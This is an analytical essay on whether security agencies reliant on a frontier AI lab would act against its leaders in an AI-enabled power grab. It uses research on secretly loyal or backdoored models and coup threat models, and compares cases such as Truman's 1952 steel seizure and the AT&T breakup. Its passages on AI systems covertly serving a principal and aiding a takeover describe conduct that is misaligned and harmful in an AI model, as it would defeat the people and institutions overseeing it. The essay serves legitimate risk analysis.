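# Whether national security agencies that depend on a frontier AI lab would act against it

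## The question and the argument from dependence

Frontier labs, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI, are companies that develop the most capable AI models. Their customers include security agencies, meaning defence departments, armed forces, intelligence services and the police bodies that handle national security.

Some AI risk researchers worry that the leaders of a frontier AI lab could use its technology for a power grab, meaning an attempt by a small group to gain control of a state, or power beyond its checks, by illegitimate means. Stopping them would fall largely to the security agencies, which may by then depend on the lab. Dependence here means the cost and delay an agency would suffer if it lost the lab's product or cooperation. People may also have moved between the agency and the lab, and the politicians in charge may favour the lab. Would agencies in that position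 be willing and able to intervene? Intervention here means any state action that restrains a lab against its will: investigation, prosecution, exclusion from contracts, seizure or breakup.

No AI company is known to have attempted a power grab, so the evidence is indirect. It comes from cases in which governments confronted companies they relied on, or chose not to, and each case only partly resembles a power grab by an AI company.

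### How a lab's leaders might seize power

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar describe the scenario at length in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), published by Forethought, a research institute that works on the long-run effects of AI. They consider AI that outperforms the best human experts at weapons development, strategic planning, persuasion and cyber offence. They published in April 2025, when AI systems were well short of this, but thought such AI plausible within five or ten years.

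The argument starts from the claim that every ruler so far has needed soldiers, civil servants and workers, who can refuse to cooperate. Mature democracies rarely see military coups because their soldiers stay loyal to the existing order. Advanced AI could remove that check in three ways. Leaders could replace staff with AI systems that openly obey one person, which Forethought calls singular loyalty. A few people could keep the strongest capabilities to themselves and use them to plan, persuade, hack or design weapons. Or somebody could build a secret loyalty into an AI model, a hidden disposition to serve one person or group against its users.

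Secret loyalty is the route that suits a company best, since the company trains the models that everyone else uses. In Forethought's account, a chief executive first replaces the lab's researchers with AI systems that answer to him. He orders those systems to make the next generation of models secretly loyal, that generation does the same to its successors, and eventually the armed forces deploy weapons that run on these models. Forethought judged in 2025 that nobody could easily do this to a prominent model without others noticing. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, a 2026 paper by Kwon and colleagues, reports that researchers can already train simple secret loyalties into models with public weights, and that these go undetected by auditors who see only a model's inputs and outputs. Forethought's *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* explains that such loyalties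 differ in how widely they activate and in how much they leave to the model's own judgment. The simplest kind makes a model take one fixed action in response to one trigger. The coup scenario would require something near the other extreme, a model that works out for itself when and how to help its "principal", Kwon and colleagues' term for the person or group it secretly serves.

Davidson thinks the company's route is harder than it may sound. He discussed the obstacles with Filan (2025) in *46*, an episode of Filan's podcast AXRP. A secret loyalty has to stay secret for years while employees, customers and auditors invent new tests, and stored copies of an old model could reveal the plot long after its release. The armed forces would be running hundreds of different AI systems from various contractors, and a lab would need a way to command all of them. Military officials already look for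 foreign infiltration of their suppliers and might catch a domestic plot by the same means. Asked how likely an AI-enabled coup by anyone in the United States was, Davidson said about 10% and called the number "very made up".

"From any quarter" matters because Forethought lists three groups who might stage such a coup, and two of them, heads of state and military officials, belong to the state that is supposed to stop it. The third is leaders of AI projects. Davidson considers a head of state better placed than a chief executive in one respect, because a president can openly demand obedient military AI and claim the authority of a commander-in-chief. An auditor would find nothing hidden, because the demand would be made in the open.

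### Five steps, and what could go wrong at each

If the plot begins in the company, though, an agency (or several between them) would have to complete five steps to stop it.

1. Notice: somebody in government sees signs that the lab's leaders are up to something.
2. Judge: officials work out whether the signs point to a power grab, to ordinary commercial ambition or to nothing much.
3. Decide: a person with the authority to intervene chooses to do it and accepts the cost.
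4. Be able to act: the agency has the legal powers, the staff and the working equipment that intervention needs.
5. Be obeyed: soldiers, police officers, the company's own employees and any automated systems involved carry out the order.

Reliance on the lab's models can do damage at nearly all of these. Ajeya Cotra makes the strongest version of the argument on the blog Planned Obsolescence. She observes that software developers now need AI to patch vulnerabilities as fast as AI can find them, just as police officers need cars to catch criminals in cars. Auditors may soon need it to spot fraud at machine speed. This is tolerable while several labs sell comparable models, and when Cotra wrote, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had stayed within a few months of one another. She worries about the point when AI does most of the work of improving AI. A company that was a few months ahead then could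 pull away until no rival system was any use against its own, and we might have to "rely entirely on Claude to protect ourselves from Claude" (Claude is Anthropic's model). The police and the military would then depend on one supplier for everything. The plotters would control the tools for noticing a plot and could withdraw the tools for acting on it. If the models took their orders from the chief executive, nobody could count on commands being carried out either.

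Cotra's argument depends on that sudden acceleration. If progress stays gradual and the leading labs stay close in capability, an agency that distrusts one lab can check that lab's models with another's, and is left with the more familiar problem of an expensive supplier.

An agency's forces could fail to obey it even if only some of their AI systems were disloyal. Davidson, speaking to Filan, draws on Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power*, which argues that military coups depend on expectations. Few soldiers want to fight their own side, so most go along with whoever they think the rest will back. Plotters seize the radio station, announce that they have already won, and rely on the lack of any denial to convince people. A minority can win this way even if the majority dislikes it. By the same logic, Davidson argues, it might be enough for a tenth of a country's military AI to be secretly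 loyal to the plotters if the other nine tenths were built to do nothing in a constitutional crisis. An agency could then give the right order in time and find its forces waiting to see what happens.

The movement of staff between government agencies and the companies they buy from or oversee, known as the revolving door, mostly threatens the earlier steps of noticing and judging. An official who used to work at the lab, or hopes to, may read ambiguous conduct charitably. But the same official knows how the lab works and whom to call, and could be the first to notice a problem. Davidson also argues that lab employees belong to the wider society and talk about remarkable things, so a plot that needed many of them would probably leak. That protection weakens as AI systems take over the employees' work.

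When political leaders side with the company, the failure occurs in deciding whether to act. Investigators may notice the signs and interpret them correctly, but then receive a stand-down order, an instruction from a political superior to stop an inquiry or not to open one. Better detection or a second supplier does little to solve this problem.

Finally, the agency or the head of state could join the power grab, with the lab supplying the models and the state supplying legal cover and force. All five steps would then fail together, because the people who should take them would be helping with the grab. Forethought's list of possible perpetrators is a reason to take this possibility seriously, so a close working relationship between a lab and a government is not reassuring merely because it is friendly.

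Forethought mentions a further route, without assessing its plausibility, in which a lab keeps a monopoly on advanced AI, grows faster than the rest of the economy and lawfully buys control of most of the country's resources. This would complicate the judgment, because an agency watching for crimes would not find any.

### A rule for when an agency acts

The effect of dependence on the decision itself can be put in one line. An agency acts when

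p × w × H > C

where p is the agency's belief that the threat is real, expressed as a probability; H is the harm the power grab would do; w is the share of that harm the agency takes into account; and C is the agency's own cost of losing the lab. The left side is what the agency expects to prevent, as it sees things, and the right side is what it expects to pay. This is ordinary cost-benefit reasoning, a way of keeping the argument straight and no more than that. Real agencies do not calculate like this, and people in them also act from duty, fear or loyalty.

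The share w is how much of the harm from a power grab a procurement office counts. The harm falls on the whole country, but the office answers for its own programmes and budget, so w may be very small if nobody will blame the office for the wider harm. Friendly ties with the company also lower w, as does a superior who wants the matter dropped.

Suppose, for illustration, that H is 1,000 and C is 10, in arbitrary units. If the agency counts all of the harm (w = 1), it acts once p exceeds 10 ÷ 1,000, or 1%. If it counts a twentieth (w = 0.05), it waits until p exceeds 10 ÷ 50, or 20%. The higher threshold is worrying because competent plotters try to keep the evidence thin, and a plot that looks 20% likely may be nearly finished. If the agency that counts a twentieth of the harm gains a substitute, meaning another supplier that can do the same job soon enough to matter, and C falls to 2, it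 acts once p exceeds 2 ÷ 50, or 4%. If instead its reliance deepens until C passes 50, the threshold passes 100%, and the agency does not act even when it is certain of the plot.

The rule assumes that intervention works. An agency that expects to fail half the time must be twice as confident before it acts, so the thresholds of 1%, 20% and 4% become 2%, 40% and 8%. An agency that doubts it would be obeyed is therefore less likely to give the order at all.

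The size of C depends on the task. The blogger jhallard, in *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?*, argues that an older model will do for many military purposes, since defence often values reliability over the latest performance, but that in cyberwarfare and scenario planning small advantages compound and only a frontier model is good enough. The post, from early 2026, also describes the top labs as swapping places within weeks or even days. If that holds, the second-best model is usually close behind, and C for most agencies comes mainly from having to move data, retrain staff and get security clearance for a new system. C would be far higher in the world Cotra describes.

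### Dependence as a reason for control

The argument so far is that dependence protects the company, but there is an equally good argument that it makes the company a target. A state that cannot do without a supplier has a strong reason to control it, and the state has the courts, the police and the army. A lab's offices, data centres, bank accounts and chief executive are all subject to warrants. Davidson told Filan that a government that tried could gain a great deal of control over how advanced AI is used, through its monopoly on force and its national security apparatus. He also thought that labs facing a few similar rivals would bargain with the executive branch from a weak position.

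In the rule, dependence raises H as well as C. The more of its work an army hands to one company's models, the more it stands to lose if the company's leaders turn on it. If deeper reliance doubles C from 10 to 20 and H from 1,000 to 2,000, the threshold for an agency with w = 0.05 stays at 20%. In a takeover attempt, w may also be higher than 0.05. The company would be threatening the agency's own command, and the agency is unlikely to discount that threat as it might discount harm to the public.

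C may also be smaller than it looks, because acting against a lab's leaders need not mean losing the lab. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?*, which starts from the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic in early 2026, describes formal seizure as the most extreme of a range of controls. Governments can claim a say over who holds a model, who may use it, when the company releases it and who has the final word. A state could take over some of those decisions and still keep the engineers and the service, provided the engineers were willing to stay.

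Davidson could not think of a weapons manufacturer that had used its own fighter planes to stage a coup. He gave two reasons. Trained soldiers have to operate the weapons, and those soldiers are committed to the rule of law. A country also buys from several manufacturers, which would all have to conspire. He thinks AI could remove both safeguards if weapons operate themselves and one or two labs supply the AI for all of them. So the arms industry's record is good evidence against such a coup when human soldiers operate the weapons and several companies supply them, but weaker evidence otherwise.

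Supporters of the argument from control should acknowledge that a government strong enough to take a lab from its leaders could also use the lab for its own ends. Davidson worries that little now would stop an executive from demanding models without safeguards, and Forethought proposes remedies meant to bind governments as well as companies.

### What would count as evidence

The two arguments lead to different predictions. If dependence shields companies, we would expect some governments to have backed off despite strong legal grounds against a supplier, with officials citing the loss of the product as their reason. We would also expect penalties to exempt whatever the agency needs, and agencies to act sooner once a substitute is available. If dependence is a motive for control, we would expect governments to act most forcefully against the suppliers they can least replace, keep receiving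 the product while they do so, and win in court or get the company to give way.

When a government attacks a company because its chief executive has quarrelled with the president, this shows that the state can act and that people will obey it, but not whether the state would notice a real plot or judge it correctly. The absence of an inquiry is also hard to interpret, because the agency may have been captured or there may have been nothing to investigate. A successful stand-down order would leave little evidence for historians.

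The size of the offence matters most. Suppose the supplier of the agency with w = 0.05 and C = 10 has committed a bribery offence with H = 50. Even with proof (p = 1), the left side is 2.5, so the agency does not act. If the same supplier attempted a power grab with H = 1,000, the agency would act once p reached 20%. An agency that tolerates bribes or monopoly pricing might therefore still act against a coup. We can learn from its leniency how large C is and whether anyone in government was weighing the wider harm at all.

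## The US government against the steel companies, 1952 and 1962

In April 1952, with American troops fighting in Korea, President Harry Truman took control of most of the country's steel mills. Ten years later, President John F. Kennedy made the same industry withdraw a price increase within days. The armed forces needed steel on both occasions, but in 1952 nearly the whole industry was about to shut down, while in 1962 the Defense Department could choose among suppliers.

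### Truman's seizure

The 1952 dispute began over pay. Most contracts between the United Steelworkers union and the big steel companies were due to expire on 31 December 1951. According to *Analysis of Work Stoppages During 1952*, a Labor Department bulletin (Herlihy, Tabroff and Willis, 1953), the companies wanted an assurance that they could recover any wage increase through higher prices. The officials who ran the wartime price controls refused to give one. On 22 December Truman referred the dispute to the Wage Stabilization Board, which was in charge of wage controls, and the union agreed to keep working while the Board considered it.

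In March the Board recommended a wage rise of 17.5 cents an hour in three stages, better benefits and a union shop, which would require employees to join the union. The union accepted and the companies refused. Charles E. Wilson, who directed the government's defence mobilization, also objected to the wage recommendation, calling it a "serious threat" to economic stability. He resigned at the end of the month when Truman disagreed.

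The union then set a strike for one minute past midnight on 9 April. A little over two hours before the deadline, Truman signed an order telling his Commerce Secretary, Charles Sawyer, to take possession of the mills and keep them running. He cited the Constitution, the laws in general and his position as commander-in-chief, but no particular statute. *Executive Order 10340* (Truman Library, 1952) covers more than eighty companies and subsidiaries. It kept the managers in their jobs and let the companies go on paying dividends, but gave Sawyer the power to set wages and working conditions. Sawyer appointed the company presidents as operating managers for the government, and they obeyed under protest and sued him.

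To defend the seizure, Defense Secretary Robert Lovett swore that a stoppage would immediately reduce weapons and ammunition production. He said military products were taking 84% of the national output of certain alloy steels. Ammunition was taking 35% of the output of another form of steel, and 80% of that ammunition was going to Korea, where the army was holding the line "with ammunition and not with the lives of our troops". Other officials swore that the country had no appreciable stocks of steel. The companies did not contest these statements, but argued that the president had no power to order the seizure.

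A federal judge ruled for the steel companies on 29 April, and the steelworkers walked out immediately. An appeals court suspended his ruling the next day, and on 2 May the union ended the strike at Truman's request. The Supreme Court took the case, *Youngstown Sheet and Tube v. Sawyer*, on 3 May. On 2 June it ruled against Truman by six votes to three, and he gave the mills back the same day. Truman or Franklin Roosevelt had appointed all nine justices, and according to The Saturday Evening Post's *American Hitler* (2022), Truman had assumed that they would support him.

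### Why Truman lost

Justice Hugo Black wrote for the majority that a president's power to seize property must come from an act of Congress or from the Constitution, and he found it in neither. Justice Robert Jackson's separate opinion, which FindLaw reproduces with the others, has proved more influential. Teaching American History's *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* notes that presidents and judges still cite it.

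Jackson sorted presidential actions into three categories, according to what Congress had done about the matter:

1. Congress has authorized the action, expressly or by implication. The president's authority is then at its greatest, because he has his own powers plus everything Congress can delegate.
2. Congress has neither granted nor denied the power. The president must rely on his own authority in a "zone of twilight" that he may share with Congress, and the result is likely to depend more on events than on legal theory.
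3. The action conflicts with what Congress wants, expressly or by implication. His power is then at its "lowest ebb", and a court can uphold him only by finding that Congress has no say in the matter.

The government admitted that no statute authorized the seizure, which ruled out the first category. Jackson ruled out the second because Congress had already passed three laws setting out how a president could obtain supplies or respond to a strike, and Truman had not followed them. The seizure therefore belonged in the third.

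The most obvious of the three was the Selective Service Act of 1948, under which the government could have placed compulsory orders for the steel it needed and seized any plant that failed to fill them. Justice Tom Clark, who voted against Truman, observed that the government never explained why it had not done this. The method could be quick. In September 1918 the army served such an order on a Pennsylvania company and seized its plant the same day.

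Truman could have taken the mills by condemnation, a formal compulsory purchase, under the Defense Production Act of 1950, the law that the Pentagon threatened to use against Anthropic in 2026. The government's lawyers called the condemnation procedure "much too cumbersome, involved, and time-consuming". The Taft-Hartley Act of 1947 also allowed the president to seek a court order postponing a strike for up to 80 days. Congress had passed that act over Truman's veto, after rejecting an amendment that would have let presidents seize plants in an emergency. Truman (1952) defended his refusal to use the act in his *Special Message to the Congress on the Steel Strike*. He argued that the union had already delayed its strike for 99 days and that a further delay by court order would favour the companies, which would have nothing to lose by waiting.

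The ruling would restrict a government facing a power grab less than the result suggests. Jackson objected to a president turning military authority inward "not because of rebellion but because of a lawful economic struggle". Justice Harold Burton noted that the country was not facing an imminent invasion or attack. Clark thought that a president could act on his own authority in a grave emergency if Congress had laid down no procedure for it. An open attempt to overthrow the government would be much closer to the situations they had in mind. But an official who thinks a plot is 20% likely has only suspicions about a company that appears to be doing lawful business. An emergency seizure could then fail as Truman's did, so the official would want a statute to rely on.

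The justices also had reasons to worry about governments with such powers. Justice William Douglas pointed out that Truman had seized the steel mills to help workers get a raise and that another president could use the same power to suppress unions. The same concern applies to a head of state who takes over an AI lab.

### What the strike did to military supply

When Truman returned the mills, the union struck again. The stoppage lasted 53 days, from 2 June to 24 July, and involved 560,000 workers. On 9 June both sides promised to help supply the troops in combat. Truman told Congress the next day that this should meet the most critical military needs but could not meet those of the whole defence programme. He asked for a law authorizing seizure. The Senate rejected a similar proposal by 47 votes to 32, then voted 49 to 30 to ask him to use the Taft-Hartley Act, but he did not use it.

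By July the shortage was affecting arms production. Herlihy and colleagues describe the closure of the Army's largest shell-producing plant and a warning from Lovett that the defence programme was "grinding to a halt". Truman was reportedly considering a partial seizure under the Selective Service Act, which he had chosen not to use in April. The companies and the union settled before he did so, largely on the terms the union had sought four months earlier. Prices had remained an obstacle until late in the dispute. Time's *The Administration* (July 1952) reports that the steelmakers came close to a deal, believing the White House had promised them an extra $5.20 a ton, but the deal stalled when Truman's assistant John Steelman withdrew the promise.

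The Saturday Evening Post gives a milder account, in which steel made before the strike met demand until production resumed. That is hard to reconcile with the closing of a shell plant, and the Labor Department's bulletin, published within a year of the strike, is the better source.

Yet the government may well have overstated the urgency in April. Time's *Steel*, written in the weeks after the seizure, describes middlemen cutting prices and a Cleveland mill executive who thought stocks were higher than at any time since the Second World War. Perhaps ordinary steel was plentiful while the special alloys for weapons were scarce. Either way, the agency estimated its own need for the product, and nobody in court tested the estimate. Truman's officials had a motive to exaggerate because they wanted to act. Officials who preferred to leave a supplier alone would also have a motive to exaggerate,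 because they could present the loss of the product as a reason to do nothing.

### Kennedy and the 1962 price rise

On the evening of 10 April 1962, US Steel, the largest producer, announced that it would raise prices by an average of $6 a ton from midnight. Kennedy had pressed the steelworkers to limit their wage demands that year, as Real Time 1960s' *U.S. Steel Announces Price Increases, Angering President Kennedy* recounts, and the announcement embarrassed him with his union supporters. Balcerek (2016), writing for S&P Global, puts the increase at about 3.5% and says Kennedy had a tacit agreement with the mills that they would not raise prices.

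At a news conference the next day, Kennedy accused the steel executives of "utter contempt" for the public. Defense Secretary Robert McNamara had told him that morning that an industry-wide price rise would add an estimated $1 billion to defence costs. House and Senate committees began investigations, according to *Steel Prices Increased*, a newspaper report from that week on Papers Past. The government also opened grand jury proceedings that could have led to an antitrust case.

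The Defense Department was a large customer and used that position too. Real Time 1960s describes a threat to divert orders to companies that had not raised their prices. *JFK Attacks the Steel Industry* (2017), from the investment newsletter Crossing Wall Street, gives a stronger version, in which the department would buy only from firms that rolled their prices back. The evidence for a threat is better than the evidence that orders moved, and there was little time for many orders to move. Meanwhile, Kennedy's advisers were working privately to keep the companies that had not yet raised prices from doing so.

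Inland Steel and Kaiser Steel announced on Friday 13 April that they would not raise their prices. Bethlehem Steel, the second-largest producer, then cancelled its increase. US Steel cancelled its own late that afternoon, after holding out for 72 hours according to Real Time 1960s' *Steel Industry Backs Down on Price Increase, Kennedy Triumphant*. Wheeling Steel, the last of the eight companies that had raised prices, did the same on Saturday morning.

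US Steel would have been in difficulty even without the Pentagon's purchasing power. Private customers could also buy from Inland and Kaiser, and once Bethlehem withdrew its price increase, US Steel would have been charging $6 a ton more than its largest competitor. The grand jury and the hostility in Congress added to the pressure, and the events came too close together for anyone to separate their effects. The order of events suggests that the alternative suppliers mattered, because US Steel withdrew its increase only after its competitors had.

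The pressure did not hold steel prices down permanently. A year later, Wheeling announced selected increases that again averaged $6 a ton. Time's April 1963 article *Steel* reports that the White House was silent for 48 hours while Kennedy's staff considered what to do and other steel companies welcomed Wheeling's lead.

### How much applies to an AI lab

Truman's seizure fits the argument that dependence gives a state a reason to control its supplier. He took over nearly the entire steel industry because the army needed steel, and he kept production going for almost eight weeks, apart from a brief strike around the start of May. He lost in court because he used a method that Congress had not approved, although at least one lawful alternative was available.

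Truman seized the steel mills in 1952 to keep the steel coming, so he never had to choose between losing it and stopping an abuse. An agency that moved against a lab's leaders might lose the lab's product, and the 1952 case offers little evidence about whether an agency would accept that loss.

Truman's method would also work poorly against lab leaders suspected of plotting. He left the company presidents in charge of the mills, which was safe because the dispute was about wages and prices and nobody doubted their loyalty. If a government took over a lab on the same terms, the suspects would still be running it. To remove them, the government would need engineers willing and able to run the systems without them. Truman also depended on his workforce, and the steelworkers stopped work within hours when the courts ruled against him.

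The 1962 dispute is the more encouraging precedent as long as several labs sell models of similar quality. A defence department could then threaten to move its work to another lab, as Kennedy's did with the steel companies. It would have to keep the other labs willing to sell and independent of the company it was confronting, which is roughly what Kennedy's advisers were doing in their private calls to the steel firms. If one lab pulled far ahead, as Cotra fears, the department would have no equivalent of Inland to turn to.

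Neither Truman nor Kennedy had to detect anything, because the union gave notice of its strike and US Steel announced its price rise. Kennedy acted quickly against a price rise that was lawful unless the companies had colluded. He also had a personal reason to act, since the increase had made him look foolish in front of the unions. A president on good terms with a lab's chief executive would have no such incentive, and the same powers would go unused.

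## The breakup of the Bell telephone monopoly and the Defense Department's objections, 1949 to 1984

In March 1952, Defense Secretary Robert Lovett asked the Attorney General to postpone an antitrust suit against the American Telephone and Telegraph Company (AT&T), a major military supplier that later also helped with government surveillance. The suit ended in 1956 with the company intact. The government sued AT&T again in 1974 and the Defense Department objected again, but the company broke up in 1984. The supplier and the objection were much the same both times, so they can't explain the different results.

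### What the military relied on

By the 1970s, AT&T had become the largest company in the world, according to *The Breakup of "Ma Bell"*, a history from the Federal Judicial Center, the research body of the US federal courts. Its subsidiary Western Electric made telephone equipment, Bell Laboratories did research, and its Long Lines division carried long-distance calls. AT&T also controlled 22 local telephone companies across the country. Together these businesses were known as the Bell System.

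In the early 1950s the military mainly needed AT&T's engineers and factories. According to History of Computer Communications' *The U.S. vs. Western Union Lawsuit*, which is about Western Electric despite its title, the company was building missiles, managing the Sandia nuclear weapons laboratory, and about to win a large contract for SAGE, a computerized air-defence system. A Western Electric handbook for new managers listed helping the government with defence and space work as one of the company's two major goals.

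By 1981 the Defense Department was more worried about the telephone network, which carried much of the communication between national leaders and the nuclear forces. AT&T alone planned the network, set its technical standards and repaired it, and in an emergency it could reroute calls across the country without negotiating with anybody. George Bolling, an army colonel who studied the breakup at the National Defense University, explains in *AT&T Aftermath of Antitrust* (1983) that officials feared losing this end-to-end control. They were also about to spend heavily on the same communications. President Ronald Reagan had said the system for commanding nuclear weapons must be "foolproof", and the department had set aside about $18 billion for 1983 to 1988 to make it so.

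### The 1949 suit and the Pentagon's letters

The Justice Department sued AT&T and Western Electric in January 1949 for monopolizing the market in telephone equipment. It wanted AT&T to give up Western Electric, which would then split into three companies. It also wanted AT&T to buy its equipment by competitive bidding and license its patents to anyone who applied.

*United States v. American Telephone & Telegraph Co* (Greene, 1983), the August 1982 opinion of the judge in the second suit, describes what happened next, relying largely on a 1959 report by the House antitrust subcommittee. On 28 February 1952 the president of Bell Laboratories asked Lovett to help get the case suspended until the Korean War ended. That day AT&T's lawyers also told the Attorney General that preparing for trial was taking key people away from defence projects. Lovett requested the suspension in writing three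 weeks later. The subcommittee found that nobody in his department had checked whether a trial would hinder the war effort, or whether the lawyers would need the engineers at all.

The Attorney General refused to suspend the case, but it made little progress. In April 1953 AT&T received two more months to hand over documents that the government had asked for in 1951.

The Eisenhower administration, which took office in January 1953, was more receptive to AT&T. In June, AT&T's general counsel met Attorney General Herbert Brownell at a judicial conference in West Virginia. According to the counsel's own memorandum, Brownell wanted to find some way "to get rid of the case". He thought the company could easily pick out a few practices to give up without really hurting its business.

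The following month, Defense Secretary Charles E. Wilson (not the mobilization director who resigned over steel) urged Brownell to settle without separating Western Electric from AT&T, writing that separation would "effectively disintegrate" the organization that critical defence projects needed. His department had asked AT&T for a memorandum explaining why the Pentagon should care about the case, and AT&T had drafted it to look like the department's own work. Wilson signed it with two fairly minor changes.

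In January 1956 the two sides agreed on a consent decree, a court-approved settlement that binds a company without a finding of guilt. AT&T kept Western Electric and its share of Bell Laboratories. In return it had to license its patents and limit itself to regulated communications, which kept it out of the computer industry. Western Electric could make only the kinds of equipment that the Bell System used, except in work for the government. The New Jersey judge approved the decree after a hearing whose transcript is six pages long.

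Three years later the House subcommittee accused Brownell of partiality "incompatible with the duties of his public office". It also complained that the Justice Department had refused to give it the files on the settlement. The Defense Department did supply documents, including internal correspondence between the Secretary and the Attorney General, but it gave AT&T the same papers one day after the company asked for them. The subcommittee's chairman was a Democrat investigating a Republican administration, so its characterizations deserve some caution, but its account of who drafted Wilson's letter came from files that AT&T and government agencies had handed over.

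Brownell seems to have wanted a settlement before Wilson wrote to him. About two weeks before the letter, he told AT&T that he wanted to be rid of the case. Justice Department officials had also begun private talks with the company in the spring, and History of Computer Communications notes that the new head of the antitrust division had inherited 144 cases and wanted to close as many as he could. A finding by California's regulators that Western Electric charged 45% less than the average of independent manufacturers weakened the case. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulated interstate telephone service, told the Justice Department that separating Western Electric was not essential. Defence needs gave Brownell a respectable reason to settle, but it is unclear whether he would have held out for more without Wilson's letter.

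### The second suit and the Reagan cabinet

The 1956 settlement embarrassed the Justice Department. History of Computer Communications describes lasting resentment among the department's permanent staff, who thought political appointees had bargained away in private what the department might have won in court. The department sued again in November 1974.

By then the complaint covered telephone service as well as equipment. A new company, MCI, was selling long-distance calls but had to reach its customers through AT&T's local lines. It accused AT&T of charging too much for poor connections. The government wanted AT&T to give up both Western Electric and the local companies. Arguments over jurisdiction and documents then halted the exchange of evidence for two and a half years. The trial opened before Greene on 15 January 1981, five days before Reagan took office.

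The new Attorney General, William French Smith, and his deputy both had past ties to AT&T, so they recused themselves from the case. That left William Baxter, a Stanford law professor and the new head of the antitrust division, in charge of it. History of Computer Communications' *The AT&T Settlement* says Baxter reported on the case directly to the White House. AT&T knew that Baxter had publicly praised the suit, and its chairman, Charles Brown, had raised Baxter's views with one of Reagan's senior advisers before the appointment.

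On 21 February, Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger wrote to Smith that AT&T's network was the only one in the country able to provide the services needed to command nuclear weapons. He recommended "very strongly" that the Justice Department not require or accept any divestiture (forced separation of part of the company) that would disrupt the facilities essential to defence command. In the letter as Bolling quotes it, Weinberger did not object to a breakup that left those facilities alone. But he soon told a Senate committee that he had urged Smith to dismiss the suit, and on 8 April his deputy, Frank Carlucci, made the same demand to Baxter in writing.

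Baxter told reporters the next day that he did not intend to "fold up my tent and go away". He also admitted that he had not known about Weinberger's February letter. A day later he issued a more conciliatory statement, saying that he could satisfy both departments' interests and would take defence needs into account in any breakup. He still promised to "litigate it to the eyeballs".

Weinberger's allies included Commerce Secretary Malcolm Baldrige, who thought Congress should set telecommunications policy and whose officials wanted an intact AT&T to compete with Japan. According to the Federal Judicial Center's history, which relies mainly on a book by the journalist Steve Coll, a cabinet task force on which Defense and Commerce had seats, but Justice did not, formally advised Reagan to end the case. Reagan gave no such order, and the decision stayed with Baxter.

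Baxter distrusted regulation and liked competition, and he worried that AT&T could use its regulated local service to undercut its rivals. Regulators set local telephone rates high enough to cover the company's costs. If AT&T spent $100 making a telephone and recorded $30 of that as a cost of local service, local rates would rise to cover the $30. AT&T could then sell the telephone for $70 without losing money, while a rival with the same costs would have to charge $100. Baxter thought the government could prevent this only by separating the regulated local companies from the rest of AT&T. He was willing to drop a case that he did not believe in, and he dismissed the government's other giant antitrust suit, against the computer maker IBM, which Goodale discusses in *AT&T and IBM*.

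### A defence study written with the defendant's help

The Defense Department set out its objections at length in a study dated 30 June 1981. It predicted that a breakup would have a serious effect on the national network in the short term and a "lethal" one in the long term, because nobody would plan the network as a whole. It also rejected the idea that several companies under contract could respond as quickly in an emergency.

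The Defense Department wrote the study for Baxter, but AT&T produced a copy at the trial and offered it as evidence in its defence. Greene held a hearing on the study's origins and explained his conclusions on 20 August in *United States v. American Tel. and Tel. Co* (Greene, 1981). Defense staff had met AT&T employees at least three times and received a box of their materials. They then let AT&T, but no other company, review the draft, and they consulted no private telecommunications firm that favoured a breakup. Nearly all the technical content came from AT&T, and nobody at the agency that prepared the study seemed to have the skills to check it. When AT&T's lawyers asked to use the study in court, the agency's general counsel agreed, although he knew that the Justice Department was representing the government in the case.

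Greene admitted the study as evidence but gave it less weight than he would have given an independent study. He accepted that the Defense Department had sincerely held these views since at least 1956 and would have expressed them without AT&T's help. He found nothing wrong in AT&T's conduct, but he criticized the defense officials for helping a defendant whom their own government was suing.

In the cost-benefit rule given earlier, C is what an agency expects to lose if it acts against a supplier. Here AT&T, the supplier, provided the estimate of C. Much the same thing had happened in 1953, and in 1952 Lovett had passed on AT&T's claims without checking them. An agency that depends on an AI lab could easily repeat the mistake, because the lab's engineers would know best how long it would take to replace their models. Another lab could offer a second estimate, but it would be hoping to win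 the contract.

### The settlement and what protected defence communications

After the government presented its evidence, AT&T asked Greene to dismiss the case. He refused on 11 September 1981, in *United States v. American Tel. & Tel. Co* (Greene, 1981). The Federal Judicial Center's history quotes him as saying the evidence showed that the company had broken the antitrust laws "in a number of ways over a lengthy period of time". AT&T could still have proved otherwise, but its lawyers expected to lose. The company also hoped Congress would pass a favourable law. The Senate passed such a bill in October, but the chairman of the House telecommunications subcommittee opposed it and proposed a stricter one.

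AT&T settled on 8 January 1982, about a month before the trial was due to end. It agreed to give up the 22 local companies, and the government agreed to lift the 1956 ban on AT&T entering other businesses. AT&T kept Western Electric, Bell Laboratories and its long-distance lines. Its executives had most wanted to keep Western Electric, and many newspapers reported the settlement as a victory for the company.

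The two sides tried to avoid a review by Greene. They filed the agreement in New Jersey as a change to the 1956 decree, then filed papers to dismiss the case in his court. The Tunney Act of 1974 requires a judge to decide whether such an antitrust settlement is in the public interest. Greene called the argument that the Act did not apply "disingenuous" and invited public comments, receiving more than 600.

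One set of objections came from the Defense Department, which still preferred an intact AT&T but now focused on how it would operate after the breakup. The settlement required the new local companies to create a single point of contact for national security and emergencies, so that officials would not have to call each company separately. The department objected that nobody had said who would pay for it, what resources it would have or whether it could give the companies orders. Greene agreed that these concerns were legitimate and told AT&T to address them in its plan for the breakup. He gave the department another chance to comment if the plan fell short. But he refused to let AT&T help run the point of contact, because that would have restored some of the ties he was cutting.

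As further safeguards, the settlement let the local companies share a central engineering organization and required AT&T to give them priority in research, manufacturing and support until September 1987. Bolling adds that Brown personally promised Weinberger that AT&T would meet defence needs.

On 1 January 1984 AT&T's local businesses became seven separate regional companies (Congressional Research Service, 1984). It is hard to check whether the breakup had the "lethal" effect that the Defense Department had predicted. Bolling, who finished his book four months before the breakup, expected extra cost and a difficult transition but thought competition might eventually give the military better communications. The Federal Judicial Center's history reports higher local bills and less satisfied customers and mentions no damage to military communications, but it is a short legal history whose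 author had little reason to look for any.

### Why the two suits ended differently

The record best supports an explanation based on who controlled each case. In 1953 the Attorney General wanted to end the suit and had the power to do it. In 1981 the decision fell to Baxter, who wanted to continue. The decision was his partly because a conflict-of-interest rule disqualified his superiors over their past work for AT&T. The rule may not have changed the result, however. According to the Federal Judicial Center's history, Smith backed Baxter, mainly because he resented other departments interfering in his own.

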